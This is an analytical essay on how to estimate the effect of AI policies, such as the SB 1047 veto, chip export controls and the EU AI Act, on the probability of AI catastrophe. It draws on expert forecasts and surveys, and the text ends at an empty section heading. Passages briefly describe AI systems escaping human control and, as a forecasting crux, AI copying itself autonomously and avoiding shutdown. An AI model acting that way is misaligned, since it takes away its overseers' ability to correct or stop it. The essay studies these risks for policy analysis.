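# Estimating how national policy decisions change the probability of AI catastrophe

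## What an estimate of a policy's effect on risk consists of

Governments may change how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, meaning very large harm, when they restrict chip exports, pass or veto bills on the most capable models, or fund institutes that test those models. An estimate of a policy's effect compares the probability of an AI catastrophe if a government adopts the policy with the probability if it does not, and puts a number on the change. The methods come from forecasting, economics and the safety analysis of nuclear plants and similar installations. Few estimates exist for single named laws, and most public argument about such laws is only about whether they help or hurt.

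On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against severe harm. How much did his veto change the probability of an AI catastrophe?

The people closest to Governor Newsom's decision to veto SB 1047 said how they thought the bill or its veto would affect safety, but did not estimate the size of the effect. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said of the veto that "we are all less safe as a result" (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. James Broughel, in a Forbes column written while the bill was still before the legislature, thought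 it unlikely to meaningfully affect existential risks (those that could end in human extinction). The blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* reports that the AI developer Anthropic told Newsom the bill's benefits likely exceeded its costs, but this was a judgement of the bill overall, not of its effect on risk. One commenter on that post wished that more people would write about how the bill would change AI risks and spend less time on industry talking points.

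A usable answer has five parts: an outcome, a date, a baseline probability, a counterfactual and a difference.

An estimate first has to define the outcome, because "AI catastrophe", meaning very large harm caused by AI, has no agreed threshold. SB 1047 targeted mass casualties or more than $500 million in property damage (Fortune, 2024). In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors took these figures from laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). The most extreme outcome is extinction. Wiener and Broughel may not disagree, because the veto could have noticeably raised the chance of a $500 million cyberattack while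 leaving the chance of extinction about the same.

An estimate also needs a date, because readers learn very little from a probability without one. Suppose a law delays a catastrophe from 2029 to 2031 and does nothing else. It lowers the probability of catastrophe by the end of 2030 but doesn't change the probability by the end of 2040.

The baseline probability is the probability of catastrophe by the chosen date if the government does not adopt the policy. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its baseline is an ordinary forecast about the actual world. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that well-known researchers give such forecasts for extinction of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. For a law already in force, such as the EU AI Act, the baseline is the probability of catastrophe in a hypothetical world where the law was not adopted.

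Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the decision gone the other way. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, some developers might have complied fully, others might have complied only on paper, and Congress might have overridden the law. After the veto, California's legislature took up a narrower bill in 2025 that would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. An estimate should therefore compare SB 1047 with everything that followed its veto, including the narrower bill. Comparing it with a permanent absence of law would probably exaggerate the veto's effect.

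The difference between the two probabilities is the effect:

effect = P(catastrophe if the policy is adopted) − P(catastrophe if it is not)

A negative effect means that the policy makes catastrophe less likely. If, to use invented figures, the probability of catastrophe by the end of 2035 were 5.0% without SB 1047 and 4.9% with it, the bill's effect would be −0.1 percentage points and the veto's effect would be +0.1 points. The "if" in the formula means that the two worlds are identical up to the moment of decision and develop separately afterwards. The effect includes reactions to the policy. Firms may move risky work elsewhere, buyers may find other suppliers, and a rival state may speed up AI development. The benefit lost through these reactions is the policy's offset.

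### Percentage points and relative reduction

A policy that lowers the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 4% lowers it by one percentage point, or by 20% in relative terms. If the probability starts at 5%, "the policy cuts the risk by 1%" could mean a fall of one percentage point, to 4%, or a fall of one hundredth of the original risk, to 4.95%. The first reduction is twenty times as large as the second.

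The two measures connect through the baseline. If a policy removes a share *r* of a baseline probability *P*, its effect is −*r* × *P*. A policy that removes a tenth of the risk gives these results:

| Baseline probability | Probability with the policy | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | −0.1 |
| 5% | 4.5% | −0.5 |
| 20% | 18% | −2.0 |

Two analysts can agree that a law removes a tenth of the risk and still report effects that differ by a factor of twenty, because one starts from a baseline of 1% and the other from 20%. Uncertainty about *r*, the fraction of risk removed, widens the range further. If *r* might be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the baseline anywhere from 1% to 20%, the effect ranges from −0.01 to −2 percentage points, a two-hundredfold difference. An estimate should include this range and state both inputs, so that a reader with a different baseline can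 redo the multiplication.

### Routes to catastrophe

People use "AI catastrophe" to mean several different events. In misuse, someone deliberately uses AI to do great harm, for instance to design a biological weapon or cripple critical infrastructure. In loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop it. AI could also lead to a race between states for military or economic advantage that ends in war.

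A policy usually acts on one of these routes, sometimes two, which limits how much of the total risk it can remove. Suppose a 5% baseline consists of 2 percentage points from misuse, 2 from loss of control and 1 from conflict, counting each catastrophe under the route that led to it. A law that prevents a quarter of misuse catastrophes, which would be a remarkable success, lowers the total by half a point, to 4.5%. If the same law also worsens relations between two powers and raises the conflict part from 1 point to 1.2, the net reduction is only 0.3 points. An estimate that covers only the route a law was written for will miss its effects on other routes, and for some policies those effects are the main subject of debate.

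### Four policies

Semiconductor export controls are the clearest example. The United States limits sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. This restricts China's access to compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Supporters hope the controls will preserve the US lead, the time by which its models are ahead of China's. Congress was close to tightening the controls in early December 2026, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*.

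SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to test whether they could cause critical harm. Its sponsors spoke mostly about misuse, such as chemical, nuclear or biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but its shutdown requirement is also relevant to loss of control.

The EU AI Act is broader than either. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk (European Commission, *AI Act*), and much of it covers uses such as hiring software and facial recognition that have little to do with catastrophe. Its rules for general-purpose models are more relevant here. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

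National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test models and study their risks, usually without the power to block a release. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, examines frontier models before their developers release them, but it cannot compel a company to hand one over (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest cyberattack test it had yet built (AFP, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, The Straits Times). Institutes like this produce information, which lowers the probability of catastrophe only if a developer, a minister or a network defender acts differently because of it.

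SB 1047 was a state bill, but it belongs beside the other three because so much of the AI industry is in California. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies there, so a rule binding the state's developers affects models used across the country and in much of the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, also described states as stepping into areas of technology policy where many saw Congress failing to act. How long states can keep doing so depends on the federal government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier models, that month so that it would override only state laws weaker than the bill itself.

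### Three ways of getting a number

The most direct way to estimate a policy's effect on risk is to ask people for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of catastrophe if the law passes and the probability if it fails. The respondents may be specialists, who give numerical judgements under a structured procedure known as expert elicitation, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

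*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes fairly close to such an estimate, and it rightly compares risk with and without mitigations. In that study, 272 experts estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm in the next five years, meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Under business as usual, they put the probability at 10% or higher for 18 of the 24. With "pragmatic mitigations", fewer risks stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 stayed above 5%. But the mitigations are a general package that no legislature has voted on, so the difference between the two estimates can't be used as the effect of SB 1047 or any other specific policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes deeper problems with surveys in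 this field: optimists about the field may be more likely to end up in the sample, answers change with the wording, and nobody has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence.

A second way is to infer the effect from what has already happened, as economists do when they study a minimum wage or a speed limit. This mostly fails for catastrophes. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review written for philanthropists, rates randomised trials of risk reduction as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. Comparisons of places or years with and without a law are subject to confounding, where a common cause makes a policy and an outcome occur together even if neither causes the other. For example, alarm over a run of dangerous incidents can lead to both a new law and a pessimistic forecast. Researchers can observe intermediate outputs, such as chips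 delivered, tests carried out or small incidents reported, and the review recommends estimating outputs of this kind. Researchers must still argue for how a change in these outputs would affect the probability of catastrophe.

The third way supplies that argument by calculating the effect through a causal chain. The analyst writes down the steps by which a catastrophe would happen, gives each a probability or a frequency, and works out which of them the policy changes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does the first part of this for large language models. It breaks a harmful scenario into parameters and has experts estimate how each one changes as models become more capable, giving a best guess and a confidence interval for each value. This procedure estimates how much AI adds to a risk. To estimate how much a law reduces that risk, an analyst would have to repeat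 it with the law's effect on each parameter included, and those effects are the least certain numbers in the calculation.

The chain also uses the other two methods, taking the value for each step from observation where data exist and from expert elicitation where they do not. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) summarises a workshop where participants doubted whether elicitation would work for questions this technical and new, partly because so few people know both AI development and the particular hazard. Still, a chain is easier to criticise than a single gut figure because a critic can point to the step that looks wrong.

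### Who wants such numbers

Governments use, or should use, estimates of a policy's effect on risk because they routinely weigh the cost of a rule against the harm it prevents. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the United States should spend more on preventing catastrophes. That kind of analysis requires an effect in percentage points. If a policy lowers the probability of an event that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents 1,000 deaths in expectation, and officials can compare that with the policy's cost. Newsom complained that SB 1047 lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", though his veto message did not contain one either.

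Philanthropists want estimates of a policy's effect on risk so they can compare grants, and campaigners want them so they can decide which policies to push for. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* starts with measures that could already win votes from both parties, such as stronger export controls and possibly whistleblower protections. But a bill's expected effect depends on how much it would lower risk as well as how likely it is to pass. Suppose one bill has an 80% chance of passing and would lower risk by 0.05 percentage points, while another has a 10% chance and would lower it by 0.5 points. The expected reductions are 0.04 and 0.05 points, so the second bill ranks slightly higher. If its effect were half as large, the first would rank higher.

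Industry has been quicker than defenders of state AI laws to quantify its case. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the total depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Defenders of state laws could likewise state their assumptions about developers' conduct and derive a probability of catastrophe from them, but their estimate could be criticized for depending on those assumptions too.

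## Choosing the catastrophe, the time span and the starting probability

A policy can lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by no more than the baseline probability. If the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is 1%, a law that prevented every such catastrophe would lower it by one percentage point, and a real law would lower it by less. The baseline depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, on the date, and on who makes the forecast. Changing any one of these can change the baseline tenfold or more.

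### How much harm counts

The most frequently quoted estimate, "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, doesn't define the harm. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The article lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. These figures don't show how much of the spread comes from disagreement about AI rather than different definitions of doom.

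Researchers avoid this by setting a threshold, but their thresholds differ widely. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, AI systems forecast events ranging from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity, according to Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has one low threshold and one very high one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counts only "existential catastrophe", defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

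| Threshold | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Some laws on frontier models |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute, lower threshold |
| 1,000 deaths or £1 billion | Automatic AI Risks Outlook, lower end |
| 100,000 deaths | A forecasting study of AI and biological risk |
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | The study of 272 experts |
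| 10% of the world population, about 800 million people | Forecasting Research Institute, upper threshold |
| Extinction or near-permanent collapse | Rosenberg and colleagues |

When a definition joins deaths and money with "or", the condition that is easier to meet sets the threshold. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. Those are annual totals across many crimes, but they suggest that a $100 billion loss is much closer to happening than a million deaths. The definition in the 272-expert study also includes a third condition, "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", according to the summary *Prioritizing risks from AI*, so the study's probabilities aren't comparable to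 forecasts of mass death.

The same people also give very different probabilities for different thresholds. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the chance of extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Moving the threshold to extinction cuts both the baseline and the largest reduction any policy could achieve by a factor of four for the experts and almost six for the superforecasters.

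Extinction is a poor threshold for judging most policies. A 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay, whose heading includes "Catastrophic, Not Existential", supports this point with a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a think tank. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few working warheads to kill everyone, though there are enough to kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. A policy that prevented an AI-triggered nuclear war would therefore score zero if only extinction counted.

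### What experts forecast in 2026

Some of the most useful recent baselines come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer new questions each month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that participants included 97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

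Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents answered once on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and once on the assumption that it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert answered as follows:

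| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An analyst who needs a single baseline has to weight the scenarios. If rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance, the baseline by 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. With even weights it is 6%. These weights are illustrative and ignore every pace between rapid and slow. The two worlds differ in their technology and perhaps in much else, so the gap between the two rows is not the effect of a policy.

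Estimates are much higher for the lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion. The median expert gave 62% by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A policy aimed at these causes could reduce a large risk, but far less of that risk involves the end of civilisation.

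The choice of date also matters because a law passed in 2026 may no longer be in force decades later, when much of the risk falls. In the rapid scenario, the probability rises by four points between 2030 and 2050, or about 0.2 points a year, and by another five points between 2050 and 2100, or 0.1 a year, though subtracting medians like this is only approximate. Moving the date from 2050 to 2100 doubles the baseline, but all the added risk comes after 2050. If a law lapses after 2030 and has no lasting effect, it can remove at most the one point that falls before then. Applying its percentage reduction to the full 10% would overstate its effect as much as tenfold.

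The AI forecasters that Harford describes gave similar probabilities of AI killing roughly a billion people: less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. This is weak confirmation, since those systems presumably learned from text that includes human forecasts.

Wave 9 also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for an AI catastrophe alone, and attributed about two-thirds of the total to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Respondents who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming involved in every way a catastrophe could happen. What counts as an AI catastrophe then depends on how analysts attribute the cause. If a terrorist group uses a chatbot for part of its work on a pathogen, one analyst may record an AI catastrophe and another a pandemic, and only the first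 would credit a law that stops the chatbot from helping.

### Why forecasters still disagree

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed AI risk for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither group changed the other's views much. This result gives little support to the idea that the two groups still disagree simply because they haven't heard each other's arguments. Critics replied that the discussion had been too shallow and that the best advocates of concern had been absent.

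In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with 22 people and much more time. Eleven were "skeptics" who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers whom the organisers expected to be above 10%. For eight weeks they read, argued on a forum, and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

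The skeptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups' estimates did not overlap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. A crux matters more the further it would move a forecast and the more likely it is to do so. In one example from the study, a concerned person starts at 25%, and an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's forecast drops to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. The average of the two new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the starting forecast: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If someone already thinks an event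 is nearly certain, their forecast can't change much when it happens.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would worry more after such a finding, and the concerned would worry less if years passed without one. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or about 5%. The other leading cruxes mostly mattered to one side only. The concerned cared about progress in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while skeptics cared about lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects, though widely debated, would have changed few minds.

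The definition of catastrophe did not explain the gap, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups came much closer, at 40% and 30%, when the question covered a thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being.

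The skeptics' underlying assumption tended to be that the world changes slowly, while the concerned started from what happened to other species after humans arrived. The concerned also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this may reflect their position rather than their temperament, because anyone predicting a break with history has to argue for it, while the other side can point to the historical record.

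A forecast can serve as the baseline for a policy estimate only if the forecaster has set aside the policy under study. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited responses by governments and the public. One went from 21% to 18%, partly because it now seemed fairly likely that the EU and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduce risk. If an analyst used that 18% as the baseline for one of those rules, the estimate would leave out the benefit that the forecast already assumes. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of Hanania made the same point about optimistic forecasts in general, saying that some of them surely assume that governments will step in.

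### Who answers

The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the 20% and the 0.12% are not estimates of what experts in general believe. Participants are usually selected less deliberately, but selection still affects most published numbers.

In February 2026, people invited to that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey on the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. These people know the arguments well, but self-selection probably raises the figure, since someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand is unlikely to make a career of working on it. Including permanent disempowerment also raises the figure. One respondent put extinction below 10%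 but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

Hanania reports lower estimates from a wider sample, a December 2024 survey of researchers. The median probability they gave for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, with a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%. The typical safety leader's estimate therefore matches the upper quartile of this sample.

Even a large survey's average depends on who replies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15% for its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Suppose, for illustration, that the people who answered such a survey gave an average probability of 10%, and the 85% who didn't answer would have given an average of 2%. The average for the whole field would then be 3.2%. If the people who didn't answer would also have averaged 10%, it would be 10%. Adding respondents doesn't resolve this uncertainty unless they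 include people who would otherwise not have replied.

### What a tenth of the risk is worth

Here is the same policy, one that removes a tenth of the risk, under three of these baselines. The calculation is illustrative.

| Baseline | Source | Removing a tenth | Removing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Skeptics, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.012 points (about 1 in 8,300) | 0.12 points |
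| 5% | Wave 9 experts, 10% of humanity by 2050, rapid progress | 0.5 points (1 in 200) | 5 points |
| 20% | Concerned group, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 2 points (1 in 50) | 20 points |

The first and last rows have the same threshold and date but differ by a factor of 167. By a skeptic's estimate, even a policy that eliminated the risk would reduce the probability of catastrophe by less than a tenth of what a concerned person expects from this modest policy.

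Both calculations assume that the policy removes the same share of the risk whatever the baseline, which may well be wrong. People with high baselines often think the problem is hard, so they might expect less of any given law. A concerned person who thinks a law removes 1% of a 20% risk would put the benefit at 0.2 percentage points. A skeptic who thinks it removes half of a 0.12% risk would put the benefit at 0.06 points, about a third as much.

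Even a small probability, or a small change in one, can matter a great deal. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance that nearly everyone dies by 0.012 percentage points saves almost a million lives in expectation. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should call for the same policy response, because both are far too high.

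### Can such probabilities inform policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that no forecaster can justify these probabilities. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a doubter.

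Induction estimates a probability from similar past events, as when an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no such reference class. Astronomers can instead deduce the risk from asteroids from a theory, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know the physics that links size to frequency and damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments behave. The remaining method is subjective judgement, where forecasters ask to be trusted because of their track records.

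Their most original argument is against relying on track records. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. For an event with a true chance of one in a million, the second forecaster's estimate is ten thousand times too high. This error will hardly ever show, because it affects only very rare events and barely changes the score when they don't happen. To be 95% sure of telling the two forecasters apart, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A superforecaster's record on elections and wars is therefore little help in judging whether 0.1% or 0.0001% is the better estimate for extinction.

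Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high, partly because of selection and partly because one common scoring rule sets no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development. They reposted the essay on AI as Normal Technology in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and held that current estimates are no more rigorous than the earlier ones. They don't oppose forecasting itself, and Narayanan advises the expert panel behind Wave 9, which he considers extremely valuable.

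One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk", as the essay claims. This seems right. A claim that a policy increases the risk needs the same kind of support as a claim that it reduces the risk. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gave a different defence in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argued that publishing probabilities lets people in a policy debate see where they disagree, even if the forecasters turn out to be wrong. That is a good reason to publish the probabilities, but a much weaker reason to base a law on them.

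Others accept much of the criticism and propose different methods. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that many catastrophic risks are unanticipated as well as unobserved, so analysts should systematically generate and refine scenarios before attaching numbers to them. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, replaces the single probability with "belief", the probability that the evidence supports, and "plausibility", the highest probability that the evidence does not rule out. In its example, one face of a die certainly has a star and three more might have one, so belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6.

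The critics mostly leave aside whether ignorance about the level of risk carries over to the difference a policy makes, and the die helps here too. If a policy wipes the star off the face that certainly has one, the chance of a star goes from somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6 to between 0 and 3/6, but it falls by exactly 1/6 whatever is on the uncertain faces. If the policy wipes one of the uncertain faces instead, the chance falls by either 1/6 or nothing. Ignorance about the total risk therefore has little effect on the estimate when a policy acts on a part of the risk that people understand, such as a known weakness in a power grid's software. But it carries over in full when the policy acts on the poorly understood part, as most measures against loss of control do.

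The lack of a reference class is thus a weaker objection to estimates of some differences in probability than to estimates of the total. It is also weaker when the task is to rank policies. If one law removes 10% of a given risk and another removes 5% of it, the first is better at any baseline. The baseline does matter when someone asks whether either law is worth its cost, or compares laws that act on different risks. In those cases, overestimating the baseline overstates the benefit by the same proportion.

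It is harder to check a forecaster's track record on how much policies change a probability than on the probability itself. If a forecaster gives one probability with a law and another without it, only one can be scored, because the law either passes or doesn't.

A second reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that analysts can describe a world without climate mitigation reasonably well, but can't do the same for a world without AI safety work, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a product that works. This is a serious objection to any estimate of what "AI safety" as a whole achieves. But an estimate for a single law requires only a description of a world without that law, in which companies still do whatever they would have done anyway.

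The Breakthrough Journal essay asks analysts to examine the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures, and suggests that the plausible remedies will be less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose. The advice is sound for estimating policy effects even if every published baseline is accurate. Harford tells of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered what sort of machine would supply it. Similarly, two people could agree on a 5% baseline but have good reason to want different laws, because one thinks most of the risk comes from misuse by terrorists and the other thinks it comes from a race between states.

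## Asking forecasters and experts for the risk with and without a policy

Three groups of researchers have come close to directly estimating a policy's effect by asking for conditional forecasts. One surveyed specialists about engineered epidemics in a study published in 2025, another surveyed 272 experts about AI risks of every kind, and the third held a small workshop in 2023 on possible US government rules. None of them asked about a named bill or a law already in force, so anyone estimating the effect of SB 1047 or chip export controls has to work out how far each result applies.

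### Safeguards against engineered epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that probability would change if large language models gained particular abilities, and if governments and companies put safeguards in place.

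The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, found its experts in leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had a doctorate. The generalists had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The median expert answered as follows:

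| Assumption | Annual probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If AI has spread the ability to make influenza this widely, the safeguards lower the annual probability by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. That is about nine-tenths of the 0.95 points that AI adds. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation. The experts forecast only 2028, but as an illustration, if the same annual risks held for a decade, the probability of at least one such epidemic would be 11.8% without the safeguards and 3.9% with them.

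That is a big effect for fairly ordinary measures, but it applies only in a world where half of non-experts can make influenza virus. Estimating the effect for the real 2028 requires multiplying it by the chance of being in that world. The experts' other answers limit this chance. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk in that world at 1.25% can give that world at most a 24% chance, because 0.24 × 1.25% already makes up the whole 0.3%. For that person, the package would lower the 2028 risk through this route by at most 0.24 × 0.85 = 0.2 percentage points. If the chance is 5%, the reduction is about 0.04 points. Screening DNA orders would add a further benefit by stopping some attackers who never use AI.

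Subtracting one group median from another can also mislead. In an invented example, three experts put the risk at 0.5%, 1.25% and 3% without safeguards, and at 0.1%, 1.2% and 0.4% with them. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, a difference of 0.85 points, as in the study. But the experts' individual reductions are 0.4, 0.05 and 2.6 points, with a median of 0.4. A survey meant to measure a policy's effect should therefore report the median of the individual differences as well as the medians of the two forecasts.

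The package combines legal requirements with company measures. AI developers protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and major economies legally require firms that sell made-to-order genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also includes a requirement that the weights of frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) be kept private, but does not specify who would impose it. SB 1047 contained no rule on DNA orders, and a screening law does not address jailbreaks, so neither can be credited with the full 0.85 points.

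An analyst also can't simply split the reduction between the two parts. Suppose screening alone would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.7%, company safeguards alone would lower it to 0.8%, and both together would lower it to 0.4%. A screening law would then reduce the risk by 0.55 percentage points if companies do nothing, but by only 0.4 points if they already protect their models. Without screening, a law requiring the company safeguards would reduce the risk by 0.45 points if no company had them, and would have no effect if every company already did. To use the survey to evaluate a single law, an analyst would have to ask the experts what companies would do without that law.

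In a smaller survey for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asked six subject experts and five superforecasters for the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6% when they assumed that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The estimates assume no new mitigation, so they don't measure the effect of any policy. They do give a rough upper limit for one kind of policy, because a safeguard that works only by denying attackers the help of AI can't remove more than the 0.5 percentage points that AI adds.

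The two surveys are not independent. Righetti co-wrote the larger one, the institute recommended his five superforecasters because they had given good answers in it, and he showed all eleven reviewers a draft with his own estimates before they gave theirs. The group was also much less certain than the medians suggest, with a 90% range of 0.1% to 3.3% for the yearly risk with AI help. The range of answers was wider for questions further from the laboratory. It covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people capable of making a virus, two for the risk of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths. A law's effect on deaths is among the questions furthest from the laboratory, where the range was widest.

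### Unspecified "pragmatic mitigations"

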